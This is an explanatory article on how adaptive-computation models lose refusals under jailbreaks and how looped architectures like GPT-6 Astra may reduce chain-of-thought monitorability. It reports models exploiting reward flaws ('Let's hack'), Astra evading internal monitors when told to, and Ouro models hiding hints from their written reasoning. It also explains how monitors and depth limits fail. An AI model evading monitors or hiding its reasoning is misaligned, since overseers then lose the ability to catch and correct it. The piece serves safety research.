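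In the three models where harmful answers clearly increased, the router's weights for the chosen experts don't have to sum to one, so dropping an expert can reduce the experts' total contribution to the hidden state. For example, if the weights are 0.3, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.1, dropping the last expert lowers their total from 0.7 to 0.6. Lowering the total weight without removing any expert increased harmful answers in all three models. Removing experts while restoring the total weight increased them only in Qwen1.5-MoE. In the other two, the smaller contribution seems to matter more than which experts are missing.

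As in FlexiDepth, the prompt mattered most. Of the 101 answers that turned harmful in Qwen1.5-MoE, 92 already differed from the original at the first token. Potraghloo and colleagues therefore ran all the experts on the prompt and the first eight tokens of the answer, then fewer for the rest. This brought the changes in the three affected models to between −0.6 and +1.3 points and kept at least 85% of the speedup for batches of 8 and 32.

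The remedy fails if a jailbreak dictates the answer's opening words or moves the harmful task to a later part of the answer. On Ling-lite, with a jailbreak that dictated the opening words, the increase was 12.5 points with the remedy and 6.8 without it. Li and Harris didn't test the same idea on skipped layers. They restored the layers on the prompt, on the answer or on both, but not on only the prompt and the first few tokens of the answer.

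### Safety tests for a model with many settings

A safety test covers only the setting it was run at, so testing the full model doesn't cover its layer-skipping version. CALM's threshold and the per-request budgets of Zheng and colleagues let an operator reduce computation when the servers are busy, so the same prompt may get a refusal when they are quiet and a harmful answer when they are busy. Testing only the highest and lowest settings isn't enough, because harmful answers don't always increase steadily as computation is reduced. Qwen3-30B-A3B gave fewer harmful answers with six of its eight experts than with all eight, but more with two.

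CALM's guarantee covers only the average difference from the full model, so an early-exit model can meet it and still lose refusals. If one request in 1,000 is a jailbreak, and the early-exit model answers every jailbreak that the full model refuses, the average difference rises by at most 0.001, far below CALM's strictest tolerance of 0.02.

An operator also needs about 880 prompts for each setting to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in harmful answers from 8% to 12%. Li and Harris's main WildJailbreak figures are consistent with a test of only 96 prompts, roughly a ninth as many. Running the same prompts through both settings can reduce the number needed. Potraghloo and colleagues recommend testing refusals at the exact number of experts each token will get, and estimate that 1,416 requests take minutes on one Nvidia A6000 chip.

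Some serving methods also limit how many different experts a whole batch may use, so the experts that process one user's request depend on the other requests in the batch. A test that sends prompts one at a time can't detect a refusal that fails only in certain batches.

Further training can change which parts of a model run, too. Zheng and colleagues trained the router of SkipGPT, another layer-skipping system, then froze it and fine-tuned the rest of the model. The share of the model's parts that ran rose from 80.75% to 97.44%, because the fine-tuning had changed the hidden states that the router takes as input. An operator who fine-tunes an adaptive model therefore has to repeat the safety tests, even if the router's parameters haven't changed.

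## Hidden reasoning in deeper models: the dispute over GPT-6 Astra

A safety test can detect when a model stops refusing harmful requests, because the harmful answer is visible. It is harder to detect when a model gives an ordinary-looking answer for a bad reason. Developers look for such cases largely by reading the reasoning that models write before they answer. Looping layers adds computation that produces no text. This became the subject of a public dispute in September 2026, after a news report that OpenAI had used looped layers in its new model, GPT-6 Astra.

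### Why safety researchers read a model's reasoning

Reasoning models write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before they answer. A model asked for two numbers that add up to 10 and multiply to 21 might first write that 5 and 5 multiply to 25, which is wrong, and then that 3 and 7 multiply to 21. These steps are ordinary tokens that the model reads back as input, so it can use them in later steps.

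Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025), in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, give two reasons why a model's written reasoning can reveal what it is doing. The first is that the model sometimes needs to write its reasoning down. In an ordinary transformer, information moves only upwards through the layers, and a result from the last layer can get back to the first only as a written token. LLaMA 2-13B has 40 layers, so it can compute through at most 40 layers in sequence without writing a token. If it writes 1,000 tokens of reasoning, the chain of computation can be up to 40,000 layers long, but it passes through readable text at least once every 40 layers. To solve a problem that needs more sequential steps than 40 layers can perform, the model therefore has to write some of those steps down.

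The second reason is that models learn from human writing, so they often explain themselves even when they could answer directly. This reason is less dependable, because a model can leave the explanation out.

A chain-of-thought monitor is usually another language model that reads the reasoning and flags suspicious passages. Such monitors have caught models that wrote "Let's hack" before exploiting a flaw in their training rewards. According to OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025), reading the reasoning can catch misbehaviour far more effectively than watching only actions and answers.

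Korbak and his co-authors consider the method incomplete. Even when a model needs to write out its reasoning, only some of that reasoning has to appear in the text, and the incriminating part may be missing. Some harmful actions also need little reasoning. The paper lists several developments that could reduce chain-of-thought monitorability, which is how far the written reasoning reveals what drove the model's answer or action. Heavy reinforcement learning may make the reasoning drift away from readable language. Rewarding a model for reasoning that looks good may teach it to write what looks good instead of what drove its answer. New architectures may let a model do long chains of reasoning internally, and the paper gives two examples, one of which is the paper that introduced Huginn.

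### The report and OpenAI's replies

On September 1, 2026, two days before the release of GPT-6 Astra, a technology news outlet, citing a person with knowledge of the model's development, reported that it used recurrent depth, another name for looping. The report compared the technique to Huginn's and said OpenAI was limiting its use to keep the written reasoning legible. The outlet's reporter discussed the "new looping reasoning architecture" on September 2 in The Information's podcast episode *OpenAI Technique in 'Astra' Model Sparks Security Concerns*.

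The first reactions were alarmed. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organization Redwood Research, warned that the change could be "the single worst development for AI security/safety to date" if the report was accurate (Hashim, 2026, *What's neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?*). "Neuralese" is an informal word for reasoning in hidden states that people can't read. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, wrote that OpenAI seemed to be crossing one of the industry's few red lines if the report was right.

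Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, replied within hours that the computation graphs of OpenAI's current frontier models, including Astra, had a depth "within a factor of two of GPT-4". A model's computation graph links each operation to the operations that use its result, and its depth is the length of the longest chain of links. Pachocki also said that chain-of-thought monitoring was fragile and getting worse, but for reasons that did not depend on architecture.

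OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on September 3 and reported that it was less monitorable. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), Astra's written reasoning contains incriminating information less often than that of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. When OpenAI instructed Astra to avoid detection, it sometimes evaded the company's internal monitors. Astra also has more control over its written reasoning, which OpenAI measured by checking how often models followed instructions about how to write it. For reasoning of 750 to 1,250 tokens, Astra complied 60.9% of the time, GPT-5.6 Sol 16.1% and GPT-5.5 Thinking 1.7%.

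According to OpenAI, the evidence that Astra can evade monitors comes largely from tests in which it was told to, and Astra behaved better than its predecessor in other tests. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, it received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour. But to the extent that the flags came from monitors that read the model's reasoning, a model whose reasoning reveals less would receive fewer of them even if it behaved no better.

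A looped transformer writes its reasoning token by token like any other model, as the Thinking versions of Ouro do. The loop runs before each token, so it adds hidden computation between tokens but does not replace the written reasoning. Some of the news coverage also confused this issue. Kahn (2026), in *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI’s Astra model could make future*, describes a looped transformer as a model whose only readable output is its final answer.

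The table separates what OpenAI has confirmed from what others have reported or inferred.

| Claim | Who supports it | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Astra repeats some of its layers | The Information, from an unnamed source | Reported, with no explicit confirmation from OpenAI |
| Its depth is within a factor of two of GPT-4's | Pachocki | An official statement, but without a figure for either model |
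| Its written reasoning is less monitorable than GPT-5.6 Sol's | OpenAI, from its own tests | Confirmed |
| Looping caused the drop | Nobody has shown it | Disputed |
| The number of loops varies with the input | Nobody | No public evidence |

The last row determines whether Astra is an adaptive model. Pachocki's statement is about depth, and the training section of OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) does not mention loops or any other feature of the architecture. Huginn, the model in the comparison, can stop at a different iteration for each token, but similarity to Huginn doesn't show that Astra does the same, because many looped models run a fixed number of iterations. For example, Nanbeige4.2-3B, an open model from July 2026, always runs its 22 layers twice. Astra may therefore be a looped model whose depth is the same for every token.

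### Opaque serial depth

Pachocki's statement uses a quantity that researchers had begun to define earlier in the year. Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah of Google DeepMind proposed measuring a model's opaque serial depth, which is the length of the longest path through its computation that does not pass through something people can interpret. If written tokens count as interpretable and hidden states do not, an ordinary transformer's opaque serial depth is proportional to its number of layers. Writing more reasoning does not increase it, because each new token interrupts the path.

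The definition leaves open what counts as interpretable. Redwood Research proposes that a point in the computation counts if it outputs tokens that the model first learned to use by imitating text or other material that people understand. The developer must not add new kinds of token without such a meaning, train the model to use the tokens as a code for its hidden states, or let training signals flow back through the tokens, which could give them meanings that match no human language. The standard allows ordinary reinforcement learning, even if it makes the reasoning illegible in practice. The measure therefore depends on architecture and ignores some kinds of training that could make the reasoning just as hard to read.

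To avoid arguments about what a "layer" is, Redwood Research counts depth in elementary operations that each combine two numbers into one. Adding up 4,096 numbers takes 12 rounds of such operations, because each round halves the count (2,048, then 1,024, and so on). For an ordinary transformer with $N$ layers, a hidden state of $w$ numbers and a text of $s$ tokens, the depth is roughly

$$D\approx N\,\big(4\lceil\log_2 w\rceil+\lceil\log_2 s\rceil+17\big)$$

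where the brackets mean rounding up. In effect, the formula charges each layer for four sums across the width, one sum across the text and 17 further steps. With 60 layers, a width of 4,096 and a text of 131,072 tokens, each layer contributes 48 + 17 + 17 = 82 operations, and the total is 4,920. For a looped model, the layers count once per iteration.

| Model | Opaque serial depth |
|---|---|
| 60 layers, width 4,096, text of 131,072 tokens | 4,920 |
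| The same with a text twice as long | 4,980 |
| The same with twice the width | 5,160 |
| The same with all layers looped twice | 9,840 |
| 120 different layers, no loop | 9,840 |
| 60 layers looped four times | 19,680 |
| LLaMA 2-13B with a text of 8,192 tokens | 3,280 |

Looping multiplies a model's depth, while making the model wider or its text longer hardly changes it. A loop adds no more depth than the same number of distinct layers would, so looping alone doesn't give a model a higher measured depth. But Redwood Research reports that open models have barely become deeper in recent years, and that no open model that reasons in text has a depth above 17,000. Doubling the depth by looping would be equivalent to years of ordinary growth.

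If the number of iterations varies, so does the depth. For such models, Redwood Research considers the maximum used in practice the most important figure. If the 60-layer model averaged 2.5 iterations but sometimes ran four, its average depth would be 12,300, and a monitor would have to allow for 19,680. Early stopping appeals to operators because it lowers the average, but the average understates how much a model could do unseen.

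Depth limits how much hidden sequential computation a model can do, but does not show how much it does. Operations also differ in how useful they are. Redwood Research attributes the high depth of the open model DeepSeek-V4-Pro to a flaw in the measure, because long chains of very small computations inflate the count. The measure's advantage is that developers can compute it from the design before training starts, whereas testing monitorability requires a finished model and a choice of tests.

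A limit is also of little use unless everyone counts operations the same way. Fabien Roger, a researcher at Anthropic, has suggested that a model still relies mainly on text if no hidden path is longer than 100,000 operations. By Roger's count, one pass through GPT-3 takes about 400 operations, so GPT-3 could loop 250 times within the limit. Redwood Research's formula gives a depth of 8,064 for GPT-3, based on its 96 layers, width of 12,288 and texts of 2,048 tokens. By that count, GPT-3 could loop 12 times.

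### How reassuring a factor of two is

OpenAI has never published GPT-4's depth, so Pachocki's statement gives a ratio between two unknown numbers. If GPT-4's depth were 4,920, the same as the example model's, Astra's could be anywhere from 2,460 to 9,840. Even 9,840 would be well within the range of open models.

Greenblatt welcomed the statement but pointed out that it would also be true of a model with a "dial" for the number of iterations that OpenAI had set low for now. He asked whether OpenAI could get better results by running Astra at much greater depth, perhaps after a little extra training. He also asked whether Astra's ability to reason without writing had risen faster than the previous trend, and whether the design made a large increase in depth a natural step for the next model. If Astra uses only a few iterations and more would not help, he wrote, the change is much less worrying.

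The worry rests on a difference between looping and stacking layers, described in *How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?*, a September 2026 post on an AI safety forum. Adding layers to an ordinary transformer makes training slower and more expensive, and developers can't add more once the model is finished. They can train a looped model with a few iterations and then try running it with many. Huginn, for example, was trained with an average of 32 iterations and still works at 64. A looped model might therefore reach a depth of 10,000 operations or more, even though no one would have built an ordinary model that deep.

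It is uncertain whether this is worthwhile. The same post summarizes results from other looped models, but an AI model wrote the summary at the post author's request, and the author had mostly not checked it against the papers. In one set of experiments on small models, accuracy rose with the logarithm of depth up to 12 iterations. In another, ordinary looped models with 318 million parameters got worse between three and six iterations and collapsed at nine, although a stabilized version trained at up to 12. The large models use few iterations. Ouro uses four, and Loopie, which has 20 billion parameters but activates only 2 billion for each token, uses two. The developers of Nanbeige found that a third pass improved the results slightly but wasn't worth the extra computation.

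Developers nevertheless have a reason to use loops. Kahn cites studies in which looped models matched ordinary ones with 50% to 90% less computing power, a range that is hard to reconcile with the fact that looping saves parameters but not operations. Sebastian Raschka, who writes technical guides to language models, describes a more careful comparison from September 2026 called SMELT. It tested models with up to 54 billion parameters, holding the computation per token, the number of parameters and the memory for keys and values roughly equal. SMELT estimated that running the middle half of the layers twice reduced the training computation needed for the same loss by 6.8% to 18%. That saving is worth having at the scale of a frontier model, but it comes from two iterations and is little evidence about whether 20 would help.

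Geoffrey Irving, a researcher at the UK AI Security Institute, doubts that limits on depth offer much protection. He asked specialists in circuit complexity, the study of what networks of simple operations can compute, and reported that a limit on depth has to be very low before it rules out much. A limit in the hundreds, which the forum post takes to mean layers, would be "a fake bound". One reason is that a network can do many things in parallel. Adding a million numbers takes only 20 rounds, so even a modest depth allows a lot of computation. Irving compares relying on such a limit to monitoring a model's reasoning without measuring how often the monitor is wrong.

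The forum post backs this up with experiments on open models. Its author had helped measure no-CoT time horizons, the length of task, measured in human working time, that a model can complete without written reasoning. Models with 1.3 times as many layers had horizons about twice as long. At that rate, doubling the number of layers would multiply the horizon by roughly six, for example from five minutes to half an hour. If this held for loops, using them to double a model's depth would be a large change. But the author warns that the models in the comparison differed in other ways, and expects an extra loop through existing layers to add less than the same number of new layers.

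Greenblatt would be reassured by a low depth if OpenAI could show that it will stay low, but Irving thinks a depth like that of today's models is already too great to guarantee anything. Irving's argument applies equally to ordinary transformers, so looping is at most part of the problem.

### Looping or greater capability

Raschka thinks Astra very likely uses loops but doubts that they explain the drop in monitorability. Pachocki's statement would also fit a model with more ordinary layers. Raschka points out that reusing layers doesn't by itself suppress written reasoning. It adds computation before the next token, as enlarging the model with more layers would.

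Raschka's main argument is that a more capable model writes less because it makes fewer mistakes and needs to correct itself less often. In the example of the two numbers, it would go straight to 3 and 7. At the same accuracy, Astra uses fewer tokens than GPT-5.6 Sol. GPT-5.6 Luna, a smaller model, uses about 80% more tokens than Sol for similar results, but nobody regards Sol as much less interpretable for that reason. Raschka adds that the drop in Astra's monitorability was mostly associated with shorter and less informative reasoning.

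The comparison of Luna and Sol covers the number of tokens, not monitorability. Length also doesn't seem to fully explain Astra's lower monitorability. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* quotes OpenAI's finding that Astra had "significantly lower" monitorability than Sol at most output lengths, for a monitor that sees the whole exchange, including the model's actions. If Astra's reasoning were merely shorter, its monitorability should have been about the same as Sol's at equal output lengths.

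OpenAI's own explanation also points to capability. Three days after the release, Pachocki (2026) wrote in *An Alien Mind* that the company's ability to rely on chain-of-thought monitoring was "progressively diminishing" and gave three reasons, none of which was looping. Models now mix their reasoning with messages to people and other AI systems, and OpenAI has to supervise many of those messages, which puts indirect pressure on the reasoning. Models have also become better at reasoning about and controlling their own reasoning. Finally, improvements in pretraining, the first stage of training on large amounts of text, have made them much smarter even when they write no reasoning.

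But the third reason doesn't rule out looping. A looped model does more computation per token, so it should be better at answering without written reasoning, whatever else changed in its training. Tomek Korbak, first author on the 2025 paper, had joined OpenAI by the time of the release and was investigating the cause. He reported that over several generations, models' control over their written reasoning had risen along with their ability to work without it. This fits Pachocki's account, but more hidden depth would produce the same pattern. The UK AI Security Institute found that Astra was far better than any earlier GPT model at mathematics without written reasoning, but cautioned that the estimate might be too high if the test questions had appeared in the training data.

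Redwood Research disagrees, based on the same public facts. It calls the cause of the drop unclear but considers the evidence consistent with greater depth being a significant factor. Settling the question would require testing the same model at different numbers of iterations, or comparing it with an unlooped model trained in the same way. Neither side has such results, and only OpenAI could run these tests on Astra. Outsiders can't measure monitorability from the product either, because OpenAI has hidden most of its models' raw reasoning from users since its first reasoning model, o1-preview. Pachocki says the company hides it because showing it to users would create pressure to make it look acceptable.

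One small experiment with a different architecture suggests that the effect of hidden computation depends on training. Raschka describes an August 2026 study of a "full-bandwidth" transformer, which passes both each token and its last hidden state to the next token. In a base model with a billion parameters, this shortened the written reasoning on mathematics problems without lowering accuracy, but the effect disappeared after the researchers trained the model to follow instructions. They didn't test whether the shorter reasoning was less faithful.

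### More loops in the same model

The comparison missing for Astra has been made for Ouro. *On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models* (Wang, Balappanawar and Zhang, 2026) ran the two reasoning-tuned Ouro models at four, six and eight iterations and measured how much their written reasoning revealed about what had decided the answer. The models were trained with four iterations. Since the parameters stay the same, any change comes from the extra iterations.

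The researchers used eight tasks from the MonitorBench benchmark. In five, the prompt includes the correct answer as the user's guess, and in the other three it includes a condition that should affect the answer. A monitoring model reads the reasoning and judges whether the tested model mentioned this information and used it. They also repeated each task with two kinds of added instruction, one telling the model not to mention the information and the other telling it that a monitor would flag any mention. These are stress tests, since nobody would normally give a model such instructions.

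A model that gets the answer right may have worked it out alone, in which case there is nothing to reveal. The score allows for this by estimating the share $R$ of correct answers that the hint accounts for:

$$R=\frac{P(\text{correct}\mid\text{hint})-P(\text{correct}\mid\text{no hint})}{P(\text{correct}\mid\text{hint})},\qquad \text{score}=\min\!\left(\frac{P(\text{flag}\mid\text{hint, correct})}{R},\,1\right)$$

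Suppose a model answers a question correctly in one of four attempts without the hint and in all four with it. Then $R$ is 0.75, so the monitor should flag at least three of the four correct answers. If it flags two, the score is 0.5 / 0.75 = 0.67. The score excludes questions on which the hint doesn't help.

On three tasks, the scores fell as the number of iterations rose. The table shows the scores for the smaller model, Ouro-1.4B-Thinking, with an instruction in the prompt not to mention the hint.

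| Task | Questions in the set | Score at 4 iterations | Score at 8 iterations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logic | 50 | 77.9% | 41.8% |
| Science | 192 | 40.8% | 23.6% |
| Engineering | 100 | 54.4% | 43.6% |

The scores on the other five tasks stayed roughly level. The drop on Logic is large enough to be convincing even though that set has at most 50 usable questions, with four attempts at each. The 11-point drop on Engineering could partly be due to chance. Wang and colleagues used Qwen3.8-27B as the judge on all tasks and checked its judgments on Logic against those of two OpenAI models. All three agreed in more than 90% of cases.

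On most tasks, the deeper versions, with six and eight iterations, were about as accurate as the version with four. Across all 32 combinations of task, model and stress test, changes in accuracy did not correlate significantly with changes in the score (−0.126 on a scale from −1 to +1). The length of the reasoning did not fully explain the drop in the score either. In some examples, the deeper version treated the user's guess as a check on its own work or did not mention it at all.

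Ouro ran at twice its normal depth without retraining, so at least one looped reasoning model has the kind of dial that worries Greenblatt. Turning it up improved accuracy only slightly, which removes most of the incentive to do so, but it lowered monitorability on some tasks. A model trained at eight iterations might differ in both respects.

Wang and colleagues also compared looped models with ordinary ones that had a similar number of parameters, layers or executed layers. They found no evidence that the looped models were generally less monitorable. This evidence is weaker than that from the first comparison, because the models also differ in their training data and in how their developers tuned them. Still, it is consistent with the view, also expressed in the forum post, that monitorability depends on how much computation takes place between tokens, so a 32-layer model looped twice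 is no harder to monitor than a 64-layer model without a loop.

The study doesn't test adaptive depth. The software that Wang and colleagues used to generate text doesn't support Ouro's halting gate, so every token went through all the iterations. Nobody has yet measured whether a model is easier or harder to monitor when a gate chooses the depth for each token. Huginn can vary its depth without a gate, but it wasn't useful for testing monitorability because it is a base model that rarely used the hints and often ignored the stress-test instructions.

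The models are also much smaller and less capable than Astra. At 1.4 and 2.6 billion parameters, they can't do the agent and coding tasks in MonitorBench, so Wang and colleagues left them out. Those are the tasks where developers most need monitoring to work.

### What developers have promised

As TNW (2026) points out, Pachocki, Greenblatt, Irving and Korbak all co-authored the 2025 paper, so both sides had already agreed on what developers should do. Korbak and colleagues recommended that developers test monitorability, publish the results with each model and take them into account when deciding what to train and release. They also recommended that a developer record in the model's system card any decision to go ahead with an architecture that made the reasoning unmonitorable. OpenAI tested Astra and published the results, including the unfavourable ones. Whether the last recommendation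 applied to Astra depends on how much its architecture contributed to the drop, which the two sides dispute.

OpenAI calls preserving chain-of-thought monitorability a core goal of its research. It says it will not accept further losses of monitorability beyond a limit, which it has not specified, unless it finds new ways to show that its models are aligned. Korbak went further in a personal statement and called on the leading laboratories to commit never to train a large recurrent model that they can't monitor.

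Several critics were more concerned about the precedent than about Astra itself. Daniel Kokotajlo, who runs the forecasting organization AI Futures Project, told Pachocki that other companies might go further even if OpenAI did not, and urged him to lead work on an industry standard with technical specifications. Redwood Research's proposal that companies publish the opaque serial depth of their models would provide one such specification. For an adaptive model, companies would have to report that depth for both the average number of iterations and the maximum the operator allows.

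Pachocki wrote in his essay that no laboratory had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer, and that he hoped voluntary slowdowns would become common until shared safety standards exist. Kahn reported that Pachocki had also said OpenAI would share more details of Astra's architecture. In October, Wang and colleagues still described Astra's use of loops as speculation.
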